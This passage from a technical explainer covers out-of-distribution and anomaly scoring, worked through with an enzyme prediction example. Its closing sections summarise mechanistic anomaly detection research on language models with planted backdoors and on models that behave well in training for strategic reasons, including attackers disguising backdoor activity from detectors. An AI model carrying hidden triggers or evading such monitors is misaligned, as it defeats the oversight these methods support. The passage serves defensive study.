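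In practice, the overall level of the logits adds little to OOD detection. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) compared OOD scores on 44 classifiers for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. With each score's threshold set to accept 95% of in-distribution images, softmax confidence accepted 52.7% of out-of-distribution images on average, the maximum logit 49.0% and the energy 53.0%.

The melting-temperature ensemble has no classes, so its closest equivalent to these scores is its predictive variance.

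### Uncertainty about the label

An output-based score measures how unsure the classifier is about which of its labels fits, and a classifier can be very unsure even about a familiar input. For example, many ImageNet photographs show several objects but carry only one label. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find such photographs and compared them with ImageNet-OOD, a collection of photographs from outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Across five networks, the largest of which was trained on internet-scale data, output-based scores separated the two sets with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The comparison is deliberately hard because it leaves out the clear photographs that make up most of ImageNet, but the ambiguous photographs are still in-distribution.

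Classifiers can also be confident about inputs unlike their training data. A small network trained to tell cars from trucks was as confident about pictures of dogs as about pictures of trucks. Larger networks trained on ImageNet were so confident about images of striped textures that all the output-based scores did about as well as guessing at detecting these images as out-of-distribution.

Li and colleagues tested 14 networks on ImageNet-OOD, textures and iNaturalist wildlife photographs to measure how often out-of-distribution inputs are mistaken for in-distribution ones. The average false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate (FPR@95) was 66.5% for softmax confidence and over 60% for each of the other three scores.

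They found even higher rates for text. BART, a language model, was trained on the Multi-NLI dataset to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It classified 96.3% of familiar test pairs correctly. Depending on the score, 95 to 96% of the pairs from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions, passed as familiar, compared with 95% for a random score. The paper's text gives a rate above 92% for QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia, but its table shows 83 to 88%.

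Missed detections matter less on SNLI than on QNLI. SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI, so this is a covariate shift, and BART may well label many of the pairs correctly. The QNLI task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, so BART's labels don't apply.

There is also a theoretical case for using label uncertainty, which Wang and Aitchison (2021) make in *Bayesian OOD detection with aleatoric uncertainty and outlier exposure*. Dataset curators tend to leave out images whose label people can't agree on. An image that fits none of the classes would probably have caused such disagreement, so high aleatoric uncertainty is a sign that curators would have left it out. This explains why softmax confidence works as often as it does. It doesn't help with the confidently labelled dogs, and the ambiguous photographs in ImageNet show that curation is far from perfect.

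### Distance between features

The best-known feature-based score, the Mahalanobis distance, measures distance relative to how much the features normally vary. Engineers compute the average features μ of each class and one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, which describes how the features vary around those averages. An input with features f gets the score

min over classes of (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ).

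Suppose the enzyme classifier has two features, which average (0, 0) for enzymes that survive and (10, 0) for those that unfold. Within each class, the features are uncorrelated and have variances of 4 and 0.25. For a new enzyme with features (4, 0), the distance is 4²/4 = 4 to the surviving class and 6²/4 = 9 to the unfolding class, so its score is 4, the smaller of the two. An enzyme with features (0, 2) is only half as far from (0, 0) in ordinary distance, but its score is 2²/0.25 = 16 because the second feature is rarely that far from its average.

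If each class follows a normal distribution with covariance Σ, this score is the negative log-density of the nearest class, apart from a constant and a factor of ½. It therefore works like a density score computed on learned features instead of the raw input. For the melting-temperature ensemble, an engineer could treat all the training enzymes as a single class.

Nearest-neighbour scores don't assume that features are normally distributed. They use the distance from the new input's features to those of the k-th closest training input, often after scaling every feature vector to length 1. If k is 5, an enzyme gets a low score only if at least five training enzymes have similar features.

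*Detecting OODs as datapoints with High Uncertainty* (Kaur, Jha and colleagues, 2021) illustrates how output-based and feature-based scores differ, using a classifier of two crescent-shaped groups of points. Softmax confidence detected out-of-distribution points near the boundary between the groups, where the classifier is uncertain. Mahalanobis distance detected only a cluster far from all the training data. Combining the two scores detected 63% of the out-of-distribution points at the 95% threshold, so many points were neither near the boundary nor far enough from the training data to be detected.

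### Missing features and irrelevant features

A feature-based score can only detect differences that the features capture. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, then tested it on pictures of dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar pictures with an AUROC of just 0.537. The network could tell cats from airplanes and trucks without features that distinguish cats from dogs, and its features for the two animals overlapped almost entirely.

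Even if one feature captures the relevant difference, random variation in the others can mask it. Suppose the features of familiar enzymes are independent standard normal variables, and foreign enzymes differ only in the mean of one feature, by 4 standard deviations. A score that uses only that feature has an AUROC of 0.995. Each additional feature adds only random variation to the squared distance, so the AUROC falls to about 0.77 with 100 features and about 0.60 with 1,000. An engineer who knew which feature mattered could drop the rest, but which feature matters depends on the foreign enzymes the model receives.

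Li and colleagues estimated how much of the error comes from each problem, using four ImageNet networks and the same three foreign datasets. They first trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that separates familiar from foreign images using the features of both. They attribute the oracle's remaining error on new images to missing features. They then used the foreign images to adjust the Mahalanobis distance, by finding the main directions in which the features vary and keeping 32, 64, 128 or 256 of them, whichever gave the best result. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, and for the two vision transformers it closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle.

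Using the top 32 directions for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of those images but worsened detection of textures and wildlife. This is good evidence that no single selection of features suits every kind of out-of-distribution input.

The paper overstates the limit when it calls the oracle's error irreducible for any feature-based method. The oracle is a linear classifier, so its boundary is flat, whereas the Mahalanobis distance gives curved boundaries. The distance would therefore detect foreign inputs that surrounded the familiar ones on all sides, which the oracle would not. Still, the overlap between cats and dogs shows that some information can be missing from the features.

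Balachandran (2026), an independent researcher, reports a similar gap between oracle and detector in the preprint *Decodable but Not Detectable*, which tested 19 settings with seven datasets of images, text and documents. A linear classifier with access to the foreign labels had an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and none of the detectors without those labels closed the gap. Balachandran presents these results as support for the argument by Li and colleagues, but adds that faulty benchmarks can also make a detector look bad.

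The example that prompted the preprint used memos as the "foreign" class in a set of scanned documents. The network had trained on memos, and they were still among the documents that defined familiar features, so the detectors correctly scored them as familiar. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.555, and a detector based on how the network responds to disturbances had 0.326, much worse than guessing. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the AUROCs rose to 0.937 and 0.911.

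### Epistemic uncertainty and the amount of data

If label uncertainty doesn't separate ambiguous inputs from foreign ones, a natural remedy is to use only the epistemic part of an ensemble's uncertainty. The ensemble's members should all be equally undecided about an ambiguous photograph, but they might disagree about a foreign one. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2023) criticises the many papers that use softmax confidence or entropy without addressing this problem, and finds only two that tried the epistemic part of an ensemble's uncertainty as an OOD score.

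Li and colleagues object to using epistemic uncertainty to detect out-of-distribution inputs, because it depends on the amount of training data. As the data accumulate, fewer models remain plausible. With unlimited data, the uncertainty about the parameters disappears, even though out-of-distribution inputs still exist.

They illustrate this with an experiment on features from a network trained on ImageNet. They trained a Bayesian final layer on these fixed features to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks, and approximated the probability distribution over the layer's parameters with a normal distribution. As they added training images, the distribution narrowed and OOD detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single network with no epistemic uncertainty.

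The straight-line model from the discussion of predictive uncertainty behaves the same way. With 100 training inputs near −2 and +2, the epistemic part of its variance at x = 10 was 0.25. With 10,000 inputs in the same places, it would be 0.0025, even though x = 10 would be just as far from the data. The variance falls because all the measurements help determine a single slope, which determines the prediction everywhere.

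A Gaussian process with a distance-based kernel avoids this. Its epistemic variance at x = 10 stays at 1.00 with either amount of data, because measurements near x = 2 carry almost no information about values that far away. In distance-aware models, a realistic amount of data in one region doesn't remove the uncertainty in another, so the argument is strongest for models in which every input shares the same few parameters.

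*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* also states that epistemic uncertainty vanishes with infinite data, yet it rates several distance-aware methods among the best for OOD detection. These methods need only one pass through one network and measure distance or density in its features, so they avoid the effect of growing data. Missing or irrelevant features can still make them fail. For example, a distance-aware method built on the network for airplanes, cats and trucks would still place the dogs close to the cats.

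Real datasets are also finite. The melting-temperature ensemble learns from a limited number of protein families, so its members can still disagree about a new one. The experiment kept the features fixed, whereas more data would normally improve the features of a full network. Li and colleagues have shown that epistemic uncertainty and foreignness are different quantities, but one can still be a useful clue to the other. How useful it is depends on the model, and the engineer has to test it on inputs like those they expect.

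### Training on foreign examples

Engineers who have examples of foreign inputs can include them in training. In outlier exposure, the network learns to classify familiar images as usual and to give every class the same probability on a set of outliers. The training penalty is

classification loss on familiar images + α · cross-entropy between equal probabilities and the outputs on outliers,

where α sets how much the outliers count. Li and colleagues used α = 0.5 to train a network on CIFAR-10, with another collection of small photographs as outliers. Detection improved for most of the six foreign datasets they tried. It did not improve for handwritten digits, probably because they look nothing like the outliers.

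However, the network became less accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, and its accuracy fell by more than 10% on pictures of the same classes that came from other sources or had noise and blur added. Training it to give low confidence on unfamiliar-looking pictures had apparently also made it worse at labelling those it could have handled. Similar training could make the melting-temperature ensemble less accurate on unseen enzyme families that it would otherwise predict well.

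Another option is to add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It correctly put bottles and cans in that class, but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups. An extra class makes sense if the engineer knows roughly what kinds of foreign input to expect.

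### Combined scores and larger models

Output-based and feature-based scores miss different inputs, so combining them should help. Kaur and colleagues combined indicators of both kinds in two detectors and used logistic regression to weight the detectors' scores. With a network trained on CIFAR-10, softmax confidence accepted 67.5% of out-of-distribution house-number images at the 95% threshold, the Mahalanobis distance accepted 46.8%, and the combination accepted 16.8%. The combination did less well on images closely related to the in-distribution classes. With another type of network, it accepted 67.9% of them, slightly more than softmax confidence alone. The researchers fitted the weights for these tests on a small sample that included out-of-distribution images, but they report similar results using perturbed in-distribution images instead.

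Li and colleagues tried a simpler combination, the sum of the standardised Mahalanobis distance and softmax confidence. It improved detection of textures for several networks but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. A combination can't recover a difference missing from the features, because the outputs are computed from them.

The richer features of larger, more broadly trained networks help more reliably. In Müller and Hein's tests, a detector using a version of the Mahalanobis distance accepted 37.5% of foreign images when the network was a medium-sized ConvNeXtV2 trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Training the network first on ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection with many more classes, lowered the share to 21.0%. A larger network with the same broad training lowered it to 18.8%.

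Part of such an improvement may come from the network having seen the "foreign" classes in training. ImageNet-OOD consists of photographs from ImageNet-21K, and Li and colleagues saw the AUROC jump for networks trained on that collection, while their accuracy on familiar images hardly changed. Scale did not remove the underlying problems either. For the largest network they tested, trained on internet-scale data, the oracle still had an error of over 5% on ImageNet-OOD, and the best ordinary score did clearly worse.

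### The best recent benchmark results

Müller and Hein defend feature distance by showing that a simple correction can greatly improve it. The Mahalanobis distance assumes that each class follows a normal distribution. If that were true, the feature vectors in a class would all have nearly the same length, like the enzymes in the earlier example with 1,000 features. In many networks the lengths vary more than this, and inputs with short feature vectors tend to get low distances whether they are familiar or not. An image of a single colour activates a network only weakly, so its feature vector is often short and it can be scored as familiar.

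The correction, called Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its length before computing the class averages, the covariance and the distance. It requires no foreign examples and no retraining. Averaged over the 44 networks and five foreign datasets, it lowered FPR@95 from 42.5% to 34.9%. Three networks did not benefit, including two whose feature vectors already had suitable lengths. The researchers also tested three networks on 17 kinds of artificial image, such as noise, and counted a failure when at least 10% of the images of one kind were accepted. The ordinary distance failed on 5, 10 and 14 of the 17 kinds on the three networks respectively, while the corrected distance failed on none.

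The results depend heavily on the kind of shift. These are the shares of foreign images accepted with one network, SwinV2-B, which had trained on ImageNet-21K first:

| Foreign images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (wildlife) | 21.1% | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| OpenImages-O (varied objects) | 32.5% | 23.2% | 9.7% |
| Textures | 51.7% | 41.5% | 28.7% |
| NINCO (hand-checked new classes) | 48.2% | 58.2% | 31.3% |
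| SSB-hard (classes close to familiar ones) | 63.8% | 81.4% | 62.0% |

Feature distance can work very well when the network's features for foreign images differ clearly from those for familiar ones, as they did for the wildlife photographs. When the foreign and familiar classes were closely related, even the corrected distance accepted most of the foreign images. The energy score accepted fewer, 47.8%, so neither output-based nor feature-based scores are best for every shift.

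The iNaturalist figures are hard to reconcile with those of Li and colleagues, who found that softmax confidence accepted 74% of the wildlife photographs with a small ResNet-18. Differences between the networks explain some of the gap, and the two papers may also have used different selections of photographs. An engineer therefore cannot assume that an FPR@95 for "wildlife" measured on one network will hold for another.

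Benchmark errors also affect the comparison. Müller and Hein note that most of the five foreign datasets contain some images of familiar classes, which a good detector should accept. NINCO is the exception because its creators checked the images by hand. On NINCO the correction helped even more, lowering FPR@95 by an average of 10.9 percentage points, and the best network accepted only 18.4% of the foreign images.

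These results weaken one part of the case against feature distance. Li and colleagues attribute much of its error to irrelevant features, which they could identify only with out-of-distribution examples. But they tested the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, and Müller and Hein removed much of its error using in-distribution data alone. The high error rates on closely related classes still fit the rest of the argument, because features that separate known classes may not separate a new class from the known class most similar to it.

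### Intensive-care patients

Medical records offer a test outside images and text. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) trained models to predict whether intensive-care patients would die in hospital, using 588 features from their first 48 hours. The data came from two American datasets, MIMIC-III, from one hospital in Boston, and eICU, from many hospitals, which together cover about 59,000 stays. The uncertainty methods included softmax confidence, dropout and three types of ensemble. For comparison, they added two simple models of the inputs, a density estimator and a network scored on how well it reconstructs a patient's record.

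The first test multiplied one randomly chosen feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000, as a faulty machine or a typing error might. A useful score should react more strongly to larger errors. For most of the uncertainty methods, the AUROC instead fell to far below 0.5 as the errors grew, so the models were more confident about corrupted records than about genuine ones. Many networks similarly grow more confident far from their training data, and averaging several networks helps little if they all become confident in the same direction. The two models of the inputs detected the large errors well.

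Realistic shifts were harder for every method to detect. Ulmer and colleagues left groups of patients out of training, chosen for example by sex, ethnicity, diagnosis or type of admission, and then tried to detect them. Only newborns were clearly distinguishable. The models of the inputs also struggled with most of the other groups, whose records overlapped with those of the remaining patients. A group can differ on average in many features without any single patient looking unusual, so part of this failure comes from the task rather than the scores.

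The harm from a missed shift depends on how much the shift reduces the predictor's accuracy. When emergency admissions were absent from the training data, the uncertainty scores detected them barely better than chance. Predictions of death were also much less accurate for these patients, with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.74 compared with about 0.85 for patients overall, so a hospital would have received worse predictions with no warning. Most of the uncertainty methods also failed to detect the shift when a model trained on one dataset was applied to patients from the other, although the two sets of records barely overlapped. In that case the predictions of death remained accurate, so an alarm would have sent doctors to check predictions that were mostly as good as usual.

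## Anomaly scores: departure from a chosen normal

Scores based on a classifier's outputs or features compare an input with the data that trained the classifier. An anomaly score can use any reference set, so someone has to choose both the set and what to compare with it: the input, the output, the gap between a prediction and a later measurement, or the model's internal activity. Because these choices can differ, two engineers who use the same formula can disagree about whether a case is anomalous without either making a mistake.

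### Choosing the reference set

Suppose a company offers the melting-temperature ensemble as a service. Its engineers could compare each new case with last week's traffic, with readings from instruments in good working order, or with past cases that an expert has audited.

Recent traffic is easy to collect, and sudden changes stand out against it, but slow changes don't because the reference set moves with them. If the average sequence length grows by 5 amino acids a week and lengths vary by about 50 within a week, no week looks unusual next to the one before, even though the average grows by 260 over a year.

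A reference set of readings from healthy machines stays fixed, so gradual wear looks anomalous, but so do harmless changes such as a warmer room. Using audited cases as the reference comes closest to making "normal" mean "correct", but there are usually few of them, and auditors seldom pick cases at random. If they mostly checked easy enzymes, a difficult enzyme will look anomalous even when the ensemble predicts its temperature well.

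### Isolation forest

Many detectors first build a model of the normal cases and then look for cases that don't fit it. Isolation forest, which Fei Tony Liu, Kai Ming Ting and Zhi-Hua Zhou introduced in 2008, skips the model. It relies on anomalies being few and different, so that a few random cuts separate them from everything else. Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner (2018), in *Extended Isolation Forest*, describe the procedure:

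1. Draw a random sample from the reference set.
2. Pick a feature at random, then a random value between the sample's lowest and highest values for that feature.
3. Split the sample in two at that value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 within each part until every case is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit.
5. Build many trees this way, each from a new sample.
6. Send the new case down every tree and count the cuts on its path.

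By default, Weka's *IsolationForest*, part of a free machine-learning package, builds 100 trees from samples of 256 cases.

Suppose a sample contains 255 enzymes that melt between 40 and 60 °C and one that melts at 90 °C. The first cut is equally likely to land anywhere in this 50-degree range, so it has a 60% chance of landing in the gap between 60 and 90 °C and isolating the outlier. If it lands at 50 °C, the part with the outlier runs from 50 to 90 °C, and the next cut has a 75% chance of isolating it. An enzyme in the middle of the group takes many more cuts to isolate, because each cut removes only some of its neighbours.

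The score compares the average path length E(h) over all trees with the average c(n) for a random tree built from n cases:

s = 2^(−E(h)/c(n)), where c(n) = 2H(n−1) − 2(n−1)/n

Here H(i) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/i, which is close to ln i + 0.577. For 256 cases, H(255) is about 6.12, so c(256) is 2 · 6.12 − 1.99, or about 10.2. A case with an average path of 4 cuts scores 2^(−4/10.2) ≈ 0.76. An average path of 10.2 cuts gives a score of 0.5, and longer paths give lower scores. Implementations often stop each tree early and add an estimate of the remaining cuts, so the path lengths they use can exceed the depth limit.

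A score of 0.76 is not a 76% probability of anything. It means only that the case was much easier to isolate than most.

Isolation forest can miss unusual combinations of feature values because each cut uses a single feature. Hariri and colleagues tested it on two clusters centred on (0, 10) and (10, 0). Points in the empty areas around (0, 0) and (10, 10) should have scored high, but they scored low, as if two more clusters existed. Cuts through a real cluster run parallel to an axis and continue across the empty space, which gives points there long paths too. For the same reason, an enzyme could pass as normal if its length and composition are each ordinary but never occur together. Hariri and colleagues largely removed this bias by letting the cuts slope in random directions, with no appreciable increase in computing time.

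The standard version also doesn't measure how far a new case lies beyond the reference set, because all cuts fall within the range of the sample. If the highest sampled melting temperature is 90 °C, a reading of 95 °C and a typing error of 950 °C follow the same path through every tree.

*Extended Isolation Forest with feature sensitivities* (2026) describes a version that also lets the user decide how much each feature should count. For a round cluster, Hariri and colleagues' version gives equal scores to points on a circle around the centre. Reducing the sensitivity to one feature stretches these circles into ellipses, so a case has to be more extreme in that feature to get the same score. An engineer could use this to tolerate unusual sequence lengths but not unusual compositions.

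### Local outlier factor and reconstruction error

Local outlier factor compares how crowded the area around a case is with how crowded the areas around its neighbours are. Ignoring a correction for very short distances, it is roughly the typical distance from the case to its k nearest neighbours divided by the typical distance from those neighbours to their own nearest neighbours, so a value near 1 is ordinary.

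Suppose neighbouring melting temperatures are about 0.5 degrees apart in one enzyme family and 2 degrees apart in another. A new enzyme 2 degrees from its nearest neighbours scores about 4 in the first family and about 1 in the second. Scoring distance relative to the local spacing is useful when groups vary by different amounts, but a 2-degree difference may be just measurement noise, so the score of 4 could be a false alarm.

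The choice of k also matters. If a faulty instrument produces five nearly identical readings, each has four close neighbours, so with k = 4 they all look normal. With k = 20, most of their neighbours are ordinary readings far away, so the five readings look anomalous.

Reconstruction error is a common anomaly score for images and sensor data. Engineers train a network called an autoencoder to compress each reference case into a few numbers and rebuild it from them. The score is the difference between a case and its rebuilt version. Engineers expect the network to compress normal cases well and others badly.

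Reconstruction error detects anomalies only if the network can't rebuild them accurately. Suppose two features are always nearly equal in the reference set, with values between −2 and 2, and the network stores only the position along the line where they are equal. It rebuilds (1, −1) as (0, 0), a squared error of 2. But a linear network rebuilds (50, 50) perfectly, although nothing in the reference set is close to it. Normal cases can also have large errors if they contain a lot of random detail, because a short summary can't preserve it.

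### One formula, two questions

None of these formulas specifies where the reference set comes from. If it consists of the model's training inputs and the formula scores a new input, the result serves as an OOD score. If the reference set is anything else, or the formula scores an output or a measurement instead of an input, the result is an anomaly score.

Suppose the rare enzyme variant from the opening example makes up 1 in 20,000 enzymes in the public database but a quarter of the ensemble's training data, because the laboratory was interested in it. In an isolation forest built from the database, only about 1% of the trees contain the variant. If a new example of it has an average path of 5 cuts, it scores 0.71.

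In a forest built from the training data, a typical tree contains 64 such variants. If two cuts separate them from the other enzymes, separating one variant from the rest takes another 7.5 cuts on average. The total path of 9.5 cuts gives a score of 0.53, which is close to ordinary. The variant is anomalous among natural enzymes but in-distribution for the ensemble.

The reverse can happen when an instrument changes. Suppose the ensemble also takes the sample's pH, a measure of acidity, as an input. In the training data, readings averaged 7.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Two weeks ago, the laboratory replaced its pH meter, and the new one reads 1.0 too high. Every reading now comes from this meter, so last week's average was 8.0. In one dimension, the Mahalanobis distance is the squared difference from the average divided by the variance:

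| New reading | Against the training data | Against last week's traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 8.0 (new meter) | 25 | 0 |
| 7.0 (old meter) | 0 | 25 |

A reading of 8.0 is out-of-distribution for the ensemble but normal compared with last week's readings. An engineer who compared inputs only with recent traffic would get no alarm, even though every input was wrong. If a technician then reinstalled the old meter, its correct readings would set off the alarm.

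### Anomalies in the reference set

Suppose the reference set is always the last seven days. When the new meter arrived, the alarm would go off at first, as it should. But once half of the readings in the set come from each meter, the average is 7.5 and the variance has risen from 0.04 to 0.29. Readings of 7.0 and 8.0 then both score 0.86, so neither looks unusual.

Anomalies in the reference set shift the mean towards themselves and increase the variance, and both effects lower their scores. In the next example, normal cases have a mean of 0, anomalies have a mean of 10, and each group has a variance of 1.

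| Share of anomalies in the reference set | Average | Variance | Score of a new case at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 5.75 | 15.7 |
| 20% | 2 | 17 | 3.8 |

An engineer who flags everything more than three standard deviations from the average (a score above 9) would catch the anomaly at 5% contamination but miss it at 20%.

Isolation forest has the same weakness. If 5% of the training data is anomalous, a sample of 256 contains about 13 anomalies. If they resemble one another, separating a new anomaly from them takes several extra cuts. Smaller samples help because a sample of 32 contains only one or two anomalies, too few to hide a new one.

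Contamination also affects the threshold. Suppose an engineer sets it to accept 99% of the reference set, but 5% of that set consists of undetected anomalies. Even if the score ranks every anomaly above the normal cases, the threshold accepts four out of five anomalies. Removing suspicious cases from the reference set first can fix this, but it may also remove rare valid cases and turn similar ones into false alarms.

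### Inputs, outputs and later measurements

An anomalous input to the ensemble might be a sequence with an unusual composition. An anomalous output might be a prediction of 98 °C when last month's predictions all fell between 45 and 75 °C. That prediction may be a mistake, or a customer may have submitted an enzyme from a hot spring. Neither an input score nor an output score would flag the enzyme that the ensemble predicted at 63 °C and the laboratory measured at 51 °C, since its sequence and predicted temperature were both ordinary.

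Once the laboratory has measured that enzyme, an engineer can score the 12-degree gap between prediction and measurement. If the gaps in audited cases average zero, a gap of 12 is extreme when their standard deviation is 3 degrees but only moderately unusual when it is 6. The engineer gets this score too late to decide whether to trust the prediction, but can use it to detect that the ensemble has started to fail on a certain kind of enzyme.

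A large gap can also mean that the measurement is wrong. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) uses a variable's relationships with other variables to distinguish faulty readings from real changes in how variables affect one another. In the enzyme example, the laboratory could heat the enzyme to 57 °C and test whether it still works. If it has stopped working, the measured 51 °C is probably right and the usual link between sequence and temperature doesn't hold for this enzyme. If it works as well as before, the measurement is more likely to be at fault.

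The paper calls a changed relationship in the data a "mechanistic anomaly". In AI safety research, the term instead refers to an output that a model produces by an unusual internal process.

### Was the output produced for the usual reason?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI systems under control, proposed mechanistic anomaly detection in 2022. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* explains it with the example of a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the security cameras will show over the next hour. In the trusted cases, the cameras show the diamond because it is still there. In a new case, the model again predicts that the cameras will show the diamond, but a robber has replaced it with a fake between two frames of video.

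The predicted images look the same in both cases, so scoring the output can't distinguish them. The input might not look unusual either. ARC therefore proposes explaining how the model's internal calculations lead it to predict a visible diamond in the trusted cases, and then checking whether that explanation also covers the new case.

Let f(x) be a number computed from the model's output, such as how strongly it predicts that the diamond will appear safe. Across the trusted cases, f varies around an average for reasons that the explanation captures. For a new case x*, we then ask how much of the difference between f(x*) and that average those same reasons account for. The answer can differ from an anomaly score for inputs, because a model may process an ordinary input in an unusual way or handle a strange input as it usually would.

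ARC hoped the method would also expose a model that behaves well in training for strategic reasons and plans to behave differently later. But the proposal depends on a precise definition of "explanation", which ARC did not have. In a later overview, an ARC researcher calls mechanistic anomaly detection an optional part of ARC's plan that is "mostly on the back burner". The researcher says nobody has yet turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture or provided serious evidence for it.

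### Tests on language models

Experiments so far have used a simpler method than explaining a model's behaviour. Researchers record the model's internal activity on trusted cases and apply an ordinary anomaly score to its activity on new ones. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose tested this on two open language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025).

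They fine-tuned the models on questions about subjects such as arithmetic, city populations and the sentiment of texts. The models learned to answer correctly when a prompt contained an "Alice-like" name, and to follow a faulty rule of thumb that was only sometimes right when it contained a "Bob-like" name. The trusted set contained only easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test set contained hard questions with twelve other names of each kind. A good detector would give the Bob cases higher scores than the Alice cases, even though the trusted set contained no Bob cases.

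With local outlier factor applied to the internal activity, the average AUROC was 0.846 for Mistral and 0.762 for Llama. Mahalanobis distance reached 0.816 and 0.741. These averages hide large differences between tasks. The table gives the mean AUROC across detectors for four of them:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 |
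| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |

Changing the formula made little difference. Across tasks and layers, the results for Mahalanobis distance and local outlier factor had a 0.97 correlation when both used the same internal activity. Detectors did somewhat better when they could also use unlabelled test cases, but this assumes that anomalies have already begun to arrive. The best of these detectors averaged 0.936 for Mistral and 0.791 for Llama.

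It is unclear how far the detectors responded to the faulty reasoning rather than to the names. In an earlier version of the test, each kind of behaviour had a single name, and the detectors could succeed by recognising it. With more names, the AUROC for Mistral fell or stayed the same on every task except modular addition, arithmetic in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. But Mistral had barely learned to answer modular addition differently for Bob, and the detectors still averaged 0.878 on that task, so they were probably still picking up something about the names.

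The detectors also did about as well on questions where the correct method and the faulty rule gave the same answer. For Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, the AUROC was 0.828 on these questions and 0.790 on the others. A detector of unusual reasons should produce this result, but so could a detector that only recognises names. In either case, an alarm on one of these questions isn't evidence of a wrong answer, because the faulty rule gives the correct answer there.

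The science questions show how a reference set can be flawed without anyone noticing. The correct label was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. So nearly every hard question was unusual compared with the trusted set, whichever name it contained, and the mean AUROC for Mistral was 0.524. Any team that can verify only easy cases risks the same problem.

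*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports much better results using influence functions instead of comparing internal activity. Influence functions estimate how much particular data affect a model's behaviour, and the method uses them to judge whether trusted data can account for an output. The paper tested it mainly on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker has trained a model to respond to. On language models, the AUROC was at least 0.98 for each type of backdoor. The method also worked when attackers had disguised the backdoor's internal activity. According to the paper, this is because the backdoor depends mostly on parameter changes that hardly affect the model's normal behaviour.

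Backdoors are probably among the easier anomalies to detect, since the attacker deliberately adds a separate mechanism. ARC recommends them as a clean first test but considers them much more artificial than the distinctions that matter most. It suggests harder tests, such as a story in which a character answers a question incorrectly. The language model may have written the wrong answer because it doesn't have the fact, or because it has inferred that the character wouldn't know it. Good performance at detecting backdoors is weak evidence that a method could separate these two reasons.

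### Mixed-up names

Researchers often use "anomaly score" for any number that might reveal a problem. *Beyond a Single Signal*, a preprint by Ray (2026), combines up to nine signals into one anomaly score. They include the entropy of an ensemble's softmax probabilities, the disagreement between its members and the Mahalanobis distance, so the score mixes label uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty and distance from the training data. For comparison, Ray also uses the negative of an ensemble's softmax confidence as an anomaly score.

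These signals can give opposite results. In one test on artificial data, a hidden cause changed two of the variables. Mahalanobis distance detected the changed cases with an AUROC of 0.738. The ensemble's confidence had an AUROC of 0.377, so it tended to be higher for the changed cases than for normal ones.

Another test used census records from which a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. In two versions, Ray changed some of the recorded income labels but not the inputs. All 13 methods, including the combined score, had AUROCs between 0.497 and 0.514. No score computed from the inputs could have done much better, because the anomaly was in the relationship between inputs and labels. Detecting it would have required scoring the gap between the predicted and recorded incomes.

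Even the direction of an anomaly score can be unclear. Ray defines the final score to be high for familiar cases and low for anomalies. An engineer who assumed the opposite would calculate an AUROC of 0.018 instead of the paper's best result, 0.982.

### Uncertainty about an anomaly score

An anomaly score is an estimate. Suppose the paths of a case through 100 isolation trees average 4 cuts, with a standard deviation of 2. The standard error of the average is 0.2, so the score of 0.76 could easily have been 0.75 or 0.77 with different random cuts. This range reflects only the randomness of the trees. A different reference set could change the score much more, as it did for the rare variant.

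*FoMo-X* (Klüttermann, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) adds an uncertainty estimate to the output of FoMo-0D, a network that takes a case and a reference set and returns an outlier score. FoMo-0D was trained on artificial datasets and needs no retraining when the reference set changes. The researchers measured the uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, using ten passes per case, then trained a small additional network to predict it in a single pass. On most of 47 real datasets, the small network's predictions had a rank correlation of at least 0.9 with the dropout values. The small network is therefore a good substitute for dropout, but the dropout values may themselves be a poor measure of how reliable a score is.

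This uncertainty is about the anomaly score, not the model output that the score is meant to check. An enzyme can have a very certain anomaly score and a very uncertain predicted melting temperature, or the other way round.

A second additional network sorts cases into four levels. On one dataset, called cardio, the levels helped to show which normal verdicts to trust:

| Level | Cases | Share wrong |
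|---|---|---|
| Surely normal | 688 | 0.6% |
| Likely normal | 132 | 15.2% |
| Likely outlier | 177 | 17.5% |
| Surely outlier | 7 | 14.3% |

The "surely outlier" level contains only seven cases, one of them wrong, so its error rate means little.

Klüttermann and colleagues also tried to predict, without labels, how well the detector would work on a whole dataset. Predicted and actual AUROCs had a rank correlation of about 0.95 on artificial datasets but about −0.01 on real ones. Predicting the best threshold worked better, with a correlation of about 0.60 on real data, but the predicted thresholds were usually too low. Engineers still need some labelled anomalies from their own data to check whether a detector works on it and to set the threshold.

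## How well the scores find wrong outputs

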